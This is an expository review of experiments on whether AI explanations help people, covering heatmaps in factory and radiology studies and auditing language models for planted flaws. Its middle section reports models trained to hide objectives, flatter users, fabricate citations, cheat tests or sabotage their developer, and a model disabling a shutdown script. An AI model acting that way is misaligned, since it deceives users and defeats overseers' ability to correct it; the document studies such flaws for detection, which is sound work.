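The greatest sacrifice was experimental control. Every doctor saw explanations in every case, so the study could not measure what they would have done without them. Nagendran and colleagues estimate that testing each of the four explanations separately would have required at least ten conditions. To avoid adding another factor, they also showed the same explanations with a patient's safe and unsafe recommendations, so doctors could not have caught an unsafe dose by noticing that the reasons for it were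 worse.

In both experiments, doctors' opinions of explanations were a poor guide to their behaviour. In the simulator, ratings of usefulness did not correlate with how much doctors looked at the explanations. Both experiments are consistent with explanations having little effect on prescriptions, but only the screen experiment tested this. The simulator has much higher physical fidelity and probably higher psychological fidelity, but the screen experiment is better evidence about explanations because it had a comparison group.

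### Circuit boards at Siemens

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, combined realistic work with a comparison group. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as a missing component. They had 35 minutes and could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one, as they do at work.

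All the workers saw an AI's quality score from 0 to 100 and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to also see a heatmap of where the AI detected possible defects. The heatmap was the only planned difference between the two groups.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faultless boards that a worker approves and the share of defective boards that the worker rejects. A worker who approved everything would be right about 86% of the boards but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). They did not slow the workers down, as both groups took about five seconds per board.

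| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Senoner and colleagues emphasise that heatmaps helped workers both follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. But the AI made very few mistakes. On its own, it found 92.9% of the defects and had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, which implies that it missed two defective boards and wrongly flagged three faultless ones. The figures for rejecting wrong advice therefore depend on five photographs.

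Most of the improvement came from workers following correct advice more often. The AI was right about the other 195 boards, and workers without heatmaps overruled it on about 13 of them, while workers with heatmaps overruled it on about 3, making about ten fewer mistakes each. Rejecting wrong advice more often prevented only about half a mistake per worker.

The task closely resembled the workers' job. They did it at the factory for their normal pay, on an interface modelled on the one they use, and they knew the products. However, Senoner and colleagues note in a preprint of the paper that defects were more common than in everyday production. They expect this to have mattered little because both groups saw the same boards. That makes the comparison fair, but the gain could still differ on a production line where workers expect almost every board to be fine.

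The researchers repeated the task online with lay people. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and their defect detection by 11.3 points, compared with 11.0 for the factory workers. The lay people could use the same picture of a faultless board, so they may not have needed much expertise to see whether a highlighted component was missing.

### Chest X-rays

In Senoner and colleagues' other experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. Again, everyone saw an AI score and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

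Radiologists with heatmaps did not find more lesions than those with only the score. All of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The published percentages imply that radiologists with only the score reported a lesion in about 32% of the clear X-rays, and those with heatmaps in about 23%. Fewer false alarms could spare patients unnecessary scans.

Heatmaps also didn't help the radiologists reject wrong advice. Radiologists with heatmaps rejected slightly less of it than those with only the score, but this again depends on five images, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Senoner and colleagues' general explanation is that heatmaps help experts both to follow right advice and to overrule wrong advice, which fits the factory results but not the X-ray results.

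The radiologists' task was less like their daily work. They used an online survey with a zoom function, answered one yes-or-no question per image, and received the same pay however well they did. They may have reported doubtful lesions more readily than at work, where a false alarm leads to more tests for a patient.

### Why the results differ

Some studies seem to favour explanations because they compare explained AI with no AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one, 35 neurosurgeons judged 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. The explained AI looks very helpful compared with no AI, but adding the heatmap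 to the prediction raised accuracy by less than one point, which was not significant.

Many studies don't test the AI's prediction without an explanation. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but a second look might have helped even without heatmaps. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the comparison group saw a standard clinical score instead of the AI's prediction, so a difference between the groups could come from the AI, the explanation or both.

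Both experiments included the AI without heatmaps, so the comparison group can't explain why heatmaps helped Senoner and colleagues' radiologists more than the neurosurgeons. There may have been too few neurosurgeons to show a gain of a few points, but there are other possible reasons.

One difference is whether people can check the explanation at a glance. When a heatmap marks a gap on a circuit board, a worker can compare it with the reference picture and see whether a part is missing. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance in mazes for a similar reason. By contrast, a doctor can't confirm a dose of vasopressor from a list of five features. A heatmap on an X-ray is in between, because it shows the radiologist where to look, but they still have to decide whether the shadow there is a lesion.

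Other evidence from imaging fits this idea. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even with additional numerical information. Nagendran and colleagues report that explanations also failed to protect clinicians from bad recommendations in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), an experiment on choosing antidepressants. But these tasks differ from inspecting circuit boards in many ways, and none of these experiments varied how easy the same explanation was to check, so the idea remains a conjecture about professionals.

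The accuracy of the AI probably matters too. In both of Senoner and colleagues' experiments, the AI alone did better than the average participant who saw only its score, so people could improve just by following it more. For the radiologists, the effect of heatmaps on the share of right answers, in percentage points, was

change = 9.7 × *a* − 6.9 × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of the AI's advice that is right, 9.7 is the increase in how often radiologists followed right advice, and 6.9 is the increase in how often they followed wrong advice. The AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so *a* was 0.9 and the gain was about 8 points. This is larger than the 4.7 points in balanced accuracy because most of the X-rays were clear. If the AI had been right only 60% of the time and the radiologists had reacted the same way, the gain would have been about 3 points.

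Radiologists might trust a worse AI less. Senoner and colleagues didn't vary the AI's accuracy or tell participants how accurate it was. A third group that saw the score and was told "this system is right about 90% of the time" would have been useful. If that group had improved as much as the group with heatmaps, the benefit would have come from reassurance rather than anything the heatmaps showed.

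An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, on diagnosing hospital patients, found a gain of only 1.5 points from explanations. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because participants also saw a deliberately biased AI, which could have lowered their trust. This is plausible but has not been tested.

The choice of outcome can decide whether an explanation appears to work. If Senoner and colleagues had measured only how many lesions the radiologists found, they would have reported no effect. In the strep throat experiment, people recommended a confirmatory test in 51% of negative cases when the AI listed the features behind its prediction, compared with 30% when they saw the standard score. The extra tests could be useful caution or wasted effort, but measuring only diagnostic accuracy would have missed them. The Imperial College researchers measured influence because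 there is no agreed correct dose for sepsis, so their null result doesn't directly contradict the gains at Siemens.

Ud Din and colleagues put more weight on the type of explanation. They conclude that heatmaps and similar methods often improve clinicians' opinions of an AI without clearly improving their decisions, and that examples and medically meaningful concepts are more promising. The conclusion about heatmaps and similar methods seems well supported by the studies they review, although they do not include Senoner and colleagues' experiment with 113 radiologists. The conclusion about examples and concepts has weaker support. The evidence for examples that they call the strongest comes from 118 people who were not medical experts, and two other favourable experiments had 10 and 16 clinicians.

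### Explanations in live work

Only four of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed took place in live or nearly live care, and their results differ. In one, 45 physicians in an emergency department saw an AI's predictions and heatmaps while diagnosing pneumonia from COVID-19. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. In another, on narrowed arteries in the neck, diagnosis improved significantly at three centres. In a third, on fetal ultrasound at six hospitals, 46 clinicians judged one kind of explanation useful in 72.4% of cases, but this doesn't show that the explanation changed what they did.

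The emergency department's result shows why live trials can be hard to interpret. If physicians ignore an AI altogether, its explanations can't help, and we learn little about whether better ones would. A live trial also needs the same comparison as Senoner and colleagues' experiments, with some clinicians or cases getting the prediction without an explanation.

Researchers often test a system outside live work even when a hospital already uses it. Zhongshan Hospital has used He and colleagues' insulin model for real-time recommendations since December 2022, but their comparison of advice with and without explanations used the records of 40 patients. Such a hospital could hide the explanation for some patients, chosen at random, and compare their blood sugar with that of the other patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, calls for similar prospective studies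 with a further group that also sees how uncertain the AI is.

Such a trial would also have to allow for clinicians who never open the explanation. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, one clinician expected to click on an explanation if the AI's estimate of a patient's risk conflicted with their own impression, but probably not otherwise. Most experiments show the explanation whether or not participants want it. If many clinicians behave this way, an explanation could be valuable in the few cases of disagreement and still barely change the average result. Researchers should therefore record when clinicians open the explanation and analyse those cases separately.

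## Finding flaws planted in AI models

Like the sepsis researchers, people who study the inside of AI models usually don't know the right answer. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. Interpretability tools are meant to show what happens in this computation, for instance by translating activations into words. If researchers using such a tool suspect that a model gave bad advice because it has learned to flatter users, they have no list of the model's true flaws to check this against.

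One solution is for researchers to train a model to have a particular flaw, give it to investigators who don't know what the flaw is, and see whether a tool helps them find it. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the laboratory animals used in biology. As with the imaginary aliens, they give up some realism to get a known right answer.

### Hospital tags on X-rays

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind on image classifiers. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. The tag is a spurious signal because it correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

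To create a flawed model, the researchers pasted a tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in the training data who had not reached puberty. They trained other models on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then checked for each flaw by adding the signal to images the model had put in other classes. They called a model flawed if this moved more than 85% of the images into the tagged class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

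In the user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend each of a set of dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings of the flawed model.

| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
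|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for the importance of chosen concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and saw concept scores rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works when the user doesn't already know what to look for. That may be slightly harsh, because explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3 even without a warning, and they mark those results as statistically significant. But a rating of 3 is not a rejection, and people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3.

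The researchers also compared explanations without participants and found that heatmaps tended to highlight the tag even in models that did not rely on it. An engineer who looked for the tag could therefore have wrongly concluded that a sound model was flawed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this problem. According to its more optimistic subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" for unknown signals.

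### A hidden objective in a language model

Samuel Marks and colleagues brought the idea to language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues gave their model the hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward model, and trained it not to reveal this. They used invented documents describing the behaviour as training material, a method that later researchers adopted.

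*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. One technique was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. Marks and colleagues also used techniques that do not require access to the model's internals, such as making it write the user's next message instead of its own reply.

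The result shows that investigators with interpretability tools can find a hidden objective. It provides little evidence of how much any one tool contributed, because there was only one model, and four teams are too few to separate a tool's value from its users' skill. The researchers also couldn't just repeat the game, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

AI agents can start each audit afresh. One of the agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten planted behaviours. *Activation Oracles* (2025) calls auditing games "controlled benchmarks" and uses them to test its own tool, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

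### Tools alone and in a whole investigation

AuditBench is the most extensive of these benchmarks. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the model not to confess using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

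The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success |
|---|---|
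| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, a program that runs test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

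The helper was a second AI model that produced many varied prompts. None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Tools that do raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. With models that had the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

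Before the main test, Sheshadri and colleagues tested versions of their tools by checking whether the output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several reasons for it. Agents neglected useful tools, and never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Models with altered activations often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent agents after false leads. Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For example, one planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

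Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. With documents and the weaker training, the agent discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs by chatting, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with each of two tools that had a helper. A researcher who compared the sparse autoencoder only with chatting would have missed that a simpler method works better.

The gap resembles the one between simulated users and real people, and it may depend on the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Agents with this tool outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, according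 to the abstract as read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026).

### The case for proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a general argument for tests like these in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards work it could check on today's models, as Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team mainly recommends choosing a real goal, called a North Star, and measuring progress with a proxy task that gives objective feedback. A proxy task is good if success on it would make you believe you were closer to the goal.

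The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on a functionally-grounded evaluation, a formal measure of how closely their features reproduce a model's activations. In hindsight, the team couldn't say how low the error had to be before the tool became useful. It learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on their features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

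The team considers the hidden-objective audit a good proxy task because it directly tests whether researchers can understand what is going on in a model. But the team warns that a method can fit the quirks of the proxy. A lie detector that only recognises open admissions such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of them but miss more strategic deception. The team is similarly wary of models with planted flaws. It considers them so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying oddities that don't occur elsewhere, and it wants a stronger justification for projects that use them.

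### Traces left by the planting

Good evidence supports this worry. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviours. They ran each model and its original version on random web text, averaged the difference in activations over the first few words, and translated it into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the results included "Culinary", although the web text was unrelated to baking.

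An agent given these results and five prompts to the models identified at least the broad topic of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example concerned the same subject, so the model learned to represent that subject all the time. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

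A tool can therefore pass a planted-flaw test by detecting that somebody recently trained the model on cakes. That ability would be of little use for finding a flaw that emerged from ordinary training on varied data.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a behaviour affects how easily tools can reveal it. They used seven methods to give small models each of three behaviours: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, but how easily tools could reveal it still varied widely. Activation oracles succeeded about 41% of the time on average across all the trained models, but only about 11% of the time on those that had acquired the behaviour during a realistic stage of ordinary training.

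This weakens the control argument. Researchers who plant a flaw decide what it is, but they don't fully control what else the training does to the model, and those side effects can determine whether a tool works. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in unrelated training data, which greatly reduced the traces in their models. Szablewski and colleagues could not confirm that this works reliably. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

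### Can an easy test set a minimum?

Some researchers accept that planted flaws are unrealistic but think that failure to find them is informative. In *Pando* (2026), models learned a rule for making yes-or-no decisions from ten named facts, and AI agents tried to predict their decisions in new cases. This is forward simulation with an AI agent as the participant. The paper argues that methods which struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real models. Baer and colleagues defended their abstract graphs similarly.

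The argument works only if planted flaws are easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give reasons to doubt that they always are, because planting a flaw can damage the model. They examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that the models had become worse at ordinary conversation and that their written reasoning looked unnatural. They then retrained the models by a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations directly into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. So a tool may fail because the test model is damaged, and do better on an undamaged one.

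Wang and colleagues recommend checking three things: that the model shows the flaw, that it keeps its general abilities, and that its reasoning and activations still resemble those of the original. They also suggest blending the flawed model with the original:

blended weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × flawed weights

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and *q* sets how much of the flawed version remains. In one of their examples, the model showed its flaw about as often at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, while its general abilities moved closer to those of the original model. At 0.6 and below, the flaw became too weak.

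They applied these checks to models with planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Realism had no consistent effect in these models. A tool that reads activations recovered more information about the racial bias from models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias from models that were better at conversation. These are correlations, but they are enough to show that we can't safely assume planted flaws are easier to find.

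### Investigators who expect a flaw

In most of these tests, the investigators know that something is wrong with the model. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and an agent gets ten guesses, so it loses nothing by suspecting everything. A company checking a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a false alarm could delay a sound product.

The scoring can also penalise a correct discovery. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the flaws their original model already had, so the benchmark would count an agent's guess as wrong if it reported one of these.

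Including models without planted flaws solves part of this. By doing so, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) discovered that heatmaps can raise false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained these three to conceal what they did. Two harmless models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because an audit that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time.

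### Flaws that nobody planted

Investigators have also found flaws in ordinary models, often without examining their internals. Anthropic's red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of test conversations at once, found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems. The model's written reasoning showed confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied, so they did not need more complicated tools.

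In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about interpretability tools. They collected odd behaviours from models' responses to real users' prompts. In one case, a model explaining a piece of code misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. An AI investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading the model and changed them to "a" and "b". The model then made the error in only one of 30 responses.

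This procedure supplies a right answer without planting anything. The researchers only need to know whether a particular edit changes what the model does, not everything that goes on inside it. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less.

They then gave another agent the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. This is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation. Some agents could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. All three had helped in tests with planted flaws, but here none of them improved on reading the conversation alone, for either of the two models tested. The result was the same with agents from three companies. Several of the researchers had helped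 to develop the tools, so the tools probably didn't fail for lack of effort.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because a planted flaw often shows up as a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation, such as a secret word, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. In natural cases, the cause is usually something in the conversation itself. The tools' outputs included both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, descriptions from natural language autoencoders explicitly stated in only 0.6% of cases that one caused the other.

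This seriously challenges the external validity of planted-flaw tests, but Karvonen and colleagues changed the task as well as the origin of the flaw. An investigator in an auditing game has to work out what the flaw is, whereas the agent in their experiment received a specific hypothesis and only had to judge it. Tools might be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for judging them. The researchers doubt this too. They looked at four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour. However, four cases are not many, and it is easier to call a cause guessable once somebody has found it.

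They also acknowledge that their own test is a proxy. Anyone who can edit the prompt can see what happens without using an interpretability tool, but interpretability matters most for questions that such experiments can't settle. To separate the effect of the task from the effect of planting, researchers could give agents the same kind of question about models with planted flaws. If the tools helped with those models but still failed on natural behaviours, planting would probably explain the difference.

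## How far results carry from one setting to another

Interpretability tools that helped with planted flaws did not help agents judge what caused the odd behaviour of ordinary models, but heatmaps helped both factory workers and lay people online inspect circuit boards. To predict whether a finding will carry over, a researcher has to ask how the test differs from the place of use, and whether any difference changes what the explanation does.

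### What has to stay the same

Methodologists usually look for such differences in four places:

- **People.** Lay people may take part in the test, while dermatologists will use the system.
- **Treatments.** Researchers may write the test's explanations by hand, while an algorithm will produce them at work.
- **Outcomes.** The test may count correct predictions of the AI's output, while the hospital cares about missed cancers.
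- **Contexts.** Participants may work alone on a web page, while hospital staff have colleagues and interruptions.

Differences between people are the easiest to correct for after a test, as long as it included some of the people the results are meant to apply to. If a tenth of the participants were dermatologists, the researcher can give their results more weight, but no calculation can make up for having no dermatologists. Tests often leave out relevant contexts in the same way, because most happen in one place at one time. Differences in treatments and outcomes are even harder to correct for, so a researcher should make both as realistic as possible from the start.

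How much has to stay the same between settings also depends on the claim. A hospital deciding whether an explanation is worth ten extra seconds per patient needs to know the size of the effect, while a researcher with a theory about when people check an AI's advice may need only its direction, which is easier to establish. If an explanation helps in several different tests, and its effect in the clinic lies between the smallest and largest effects in those tests, then it helps in the clinic too. But that range is only likely to include the clinic's effect if the tests are different enough. Tests about alien food and alien medicine are so similar that the effect in a hospital could easily lie outside the range they cover.

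### Reweighting a result

If a researcher knows which condition changes the effect, she can sometimes calculate what to expect elsewhere:

target effect = Σ *e*ₖ × *w*ₖ

Here *e*ₖ is the effect of the explanation in condition *k*, *w*ₖ is the share of decisions in the target setting that fall under that condition, and Σ means adding up the results for all conditions.

Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 10 percentage points when people have ample time and has no effect when they are under time pressure. In the laboratory, people have ample time for 90% of decisions, so the average gain is 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. At work, they have ample time for only 20%, so the average gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The laboratory result is correct, but a company that expected the same gain at work would overestimate it by 7 points.

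This calculation assumes the effect within each condition is the same in both settings. If the workers are experts who gain only 4 points even with ample time, the gain at work is 0.8 points instead of 2.

The test must also include every condition that matters. If everyone in the laboratory had ample time, the researcher would know only that the gain at work is 2 + 0.8 × *e*, where *e* is the unknown effect under time pressure. If the explanation distracts hurried people and lowers their performance by 5 points, the total is −2, so the explanation does harm at work even though it helped in the laboratory.

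Somebody also has to find out how often workers really have ample time, and the explanation must not change how often they do. Some explanations slowed the fraud analysts by about ten seconds per order. In a busy office, such a delay could leave less time for the next order, which would make the 20% too high.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the new estimate may be very imprecise. Suppose the laboratory result comes from 1,000 independent decisions, half of them made with the explanation, and people are right about 70% of the time. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, is about 3 points for the laboratory average. But only 100 of those decisions were made under time pressure, and they now count for 80% of the result. The standard error for the workplace is therefore about 7 points, and the estimate of 2 points is compatible with effects from roughly −12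 to 16 points. If the researcher had put half of the 1,000 decisions under time pressure, the standard error for the workplace would have been about 3.4 points.

### When the data change the ranking

An important condition can be easy to overlook. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) ran an online study that showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. The explanations were bar charts of each feature's importance. Some came from SHAP, and others came from the weights of ridge or lasso regression, two simple types of model. A placebo group saw random numbers.

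Half the design used 19 numerical features. The other half added eight more, six of them categorical, which made the data sparser. The table shows the share of correct choices.

| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Ridge was the best of the four with dense data and the worst with sparse data. The participants, the task and the look of the charts were the same in both cases, so a researcher who had tested only one dataset would have had little reason to expect the reversal.

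By the reweighting formula, SHAP would be better than ridge overall if more than about 10% of the comparisons involved sparse data, because its advantage there (22.8 points) is much larger than its disadvantage with dense data (2.5 points). But each participant judged the same ten pairs of explained predictions, and Dinu and colleagues found that the choice of example strongly affected the results. Even the placebo group did well with sparse data. The researchers suggest that this group may have picked the model with the smaller error on the example they saw, which was the right answer in six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones. The 10% threshold could be quite different with other examples.

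### Laboratory and field results in psychology

Anderson and colleagues (1999) compared laboratory and field research on 38 topics and found a correlation of 0.73 between the effects in the two settings. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) found almost the same overall correlation for 217 pairs of average effects from 82 meta-analyses, but it differed greatly between subfields and between small and large effects.

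| Laboratory effects | Pairs | Correlation with field effects | Reversed in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without one outlier | 216 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Occupational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 3% |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Small | 112 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium | 66 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large | 38 | 0.83 | 3% |

Without occupational psychology, the overall correlation falls to 0.55. Even a high correlation doesn't mean that effects keep their size. If every effect were half as large in the field, the correlation would still be 1. In Mitchell's data, the differences between laboratory and field effects averaged almost zero, but their standard deviation was 0.18, while the average effect was only 0.17. So individual effects often changed by about as much as the average effect.

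To explain why occupational psychology did so well, Mitchell told the Association for Psychological Science that occupational researchers often try to "bring the field into the lab", while social psychologists try to produce the right thoughts and feelings with different materials. Mitchell therefore recommends more realistic materials and more field studies. This is some evidence against simulator researchers' view that psychological fidelity matters more than physical resemblance.

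The difference between occupational and social psychology is not strong evidence, because the subfields also differ in other ways. About 40% of the occupational effects were small, compared with about 65% of the social ones, and small effects reverse more easily. Effect size probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the correlation between laboratory and field results for small effects alone was still higher in occupational psychology (0.53 compared with 0.30), though these estimates are so uncertain that the true values could be equal. On leadership, laboratory results matched field results better in social psychology (0.93 compared with 0.63), but there were only seven and ten pairs to compare.

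Both comparisons also cover only topics that have been studied enough in both kinds of setting for a meta-analysis. A new finding about explanations of AI doesn't have that many studies behind it. Fradera (2012), in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*, warns that even the good results for occupational psychology don't justify confidence that a particular laboratory effect will keep its strength or direction outside the laboratory.

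The figures for small effects are the most worrying for research on explanations, because the average gain in Haag's meta-analysis was only 0.09 standard deviations, and even 0.2 is conventionally considered small. If one explanation outperforms another by a similar margin in an online test, there is a real chance that the other will do better in the workplace.

### What meta-analyses find about people and AI

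As far as the published meta-analyses show, no comparable collection of paired laboratory and field results exists for explanations of AI. The meta-analyses instead compare experiments that differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The paper's supplement shows that this second result depends on which was better alone. The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better, and beat the people by 0.46 when the people were better.

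A test with novices can mislead researchers about experts. If the AI outperforms the novices, the researcher may conclude that people only worsen its results, even though experts who outperform the same AI might gain from its advice. Human-AI combinations also did better on creative tasks than on decisions, but only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, and their average of 0.19 was not significantly different from zero.

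The general pattern has carried over to newer AI, although the systems have changed a lot. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35).

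The averages are much less informative about any single application. About 93% of the variation in how much better or worse people did with AI than alone reflected real differences between experiments, not chance. Crowdworkers, for example, gained less from AI than other participants did, so cheap online tests that rely on them may underestimate how much AI helps professionals. But experiments with crowdworkers probably also use different tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their comparisons can't separate these causes.

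Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). This doesn't contradict the tiny average effect that Haag found for adding an explanation to AI advice. Vaccaro's team compared people who had AI with people who had none, so the larger gain could come from better AI or easier tasks in the experiments that included explanations.

Haag's average may even be too high. Explanations added only 0.05 standard deviations in studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. The results were also fairly consistent, with real differences between experiments accounting for about half of the variation, and for only 15% after Haag removed five unusual results. So the finding that explanations add little to accuracy seems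 to carry over well, at least among the classification tasks that researchers have tested.

To keep the studies comparable, Haag left experiments in which people predicted the AI's output (forward simulation) out of the meta-analysis. It therefore can't show whether explanations that help people predict the output also help them make decisions, which researchers who rely on forward simulation would most like to know.

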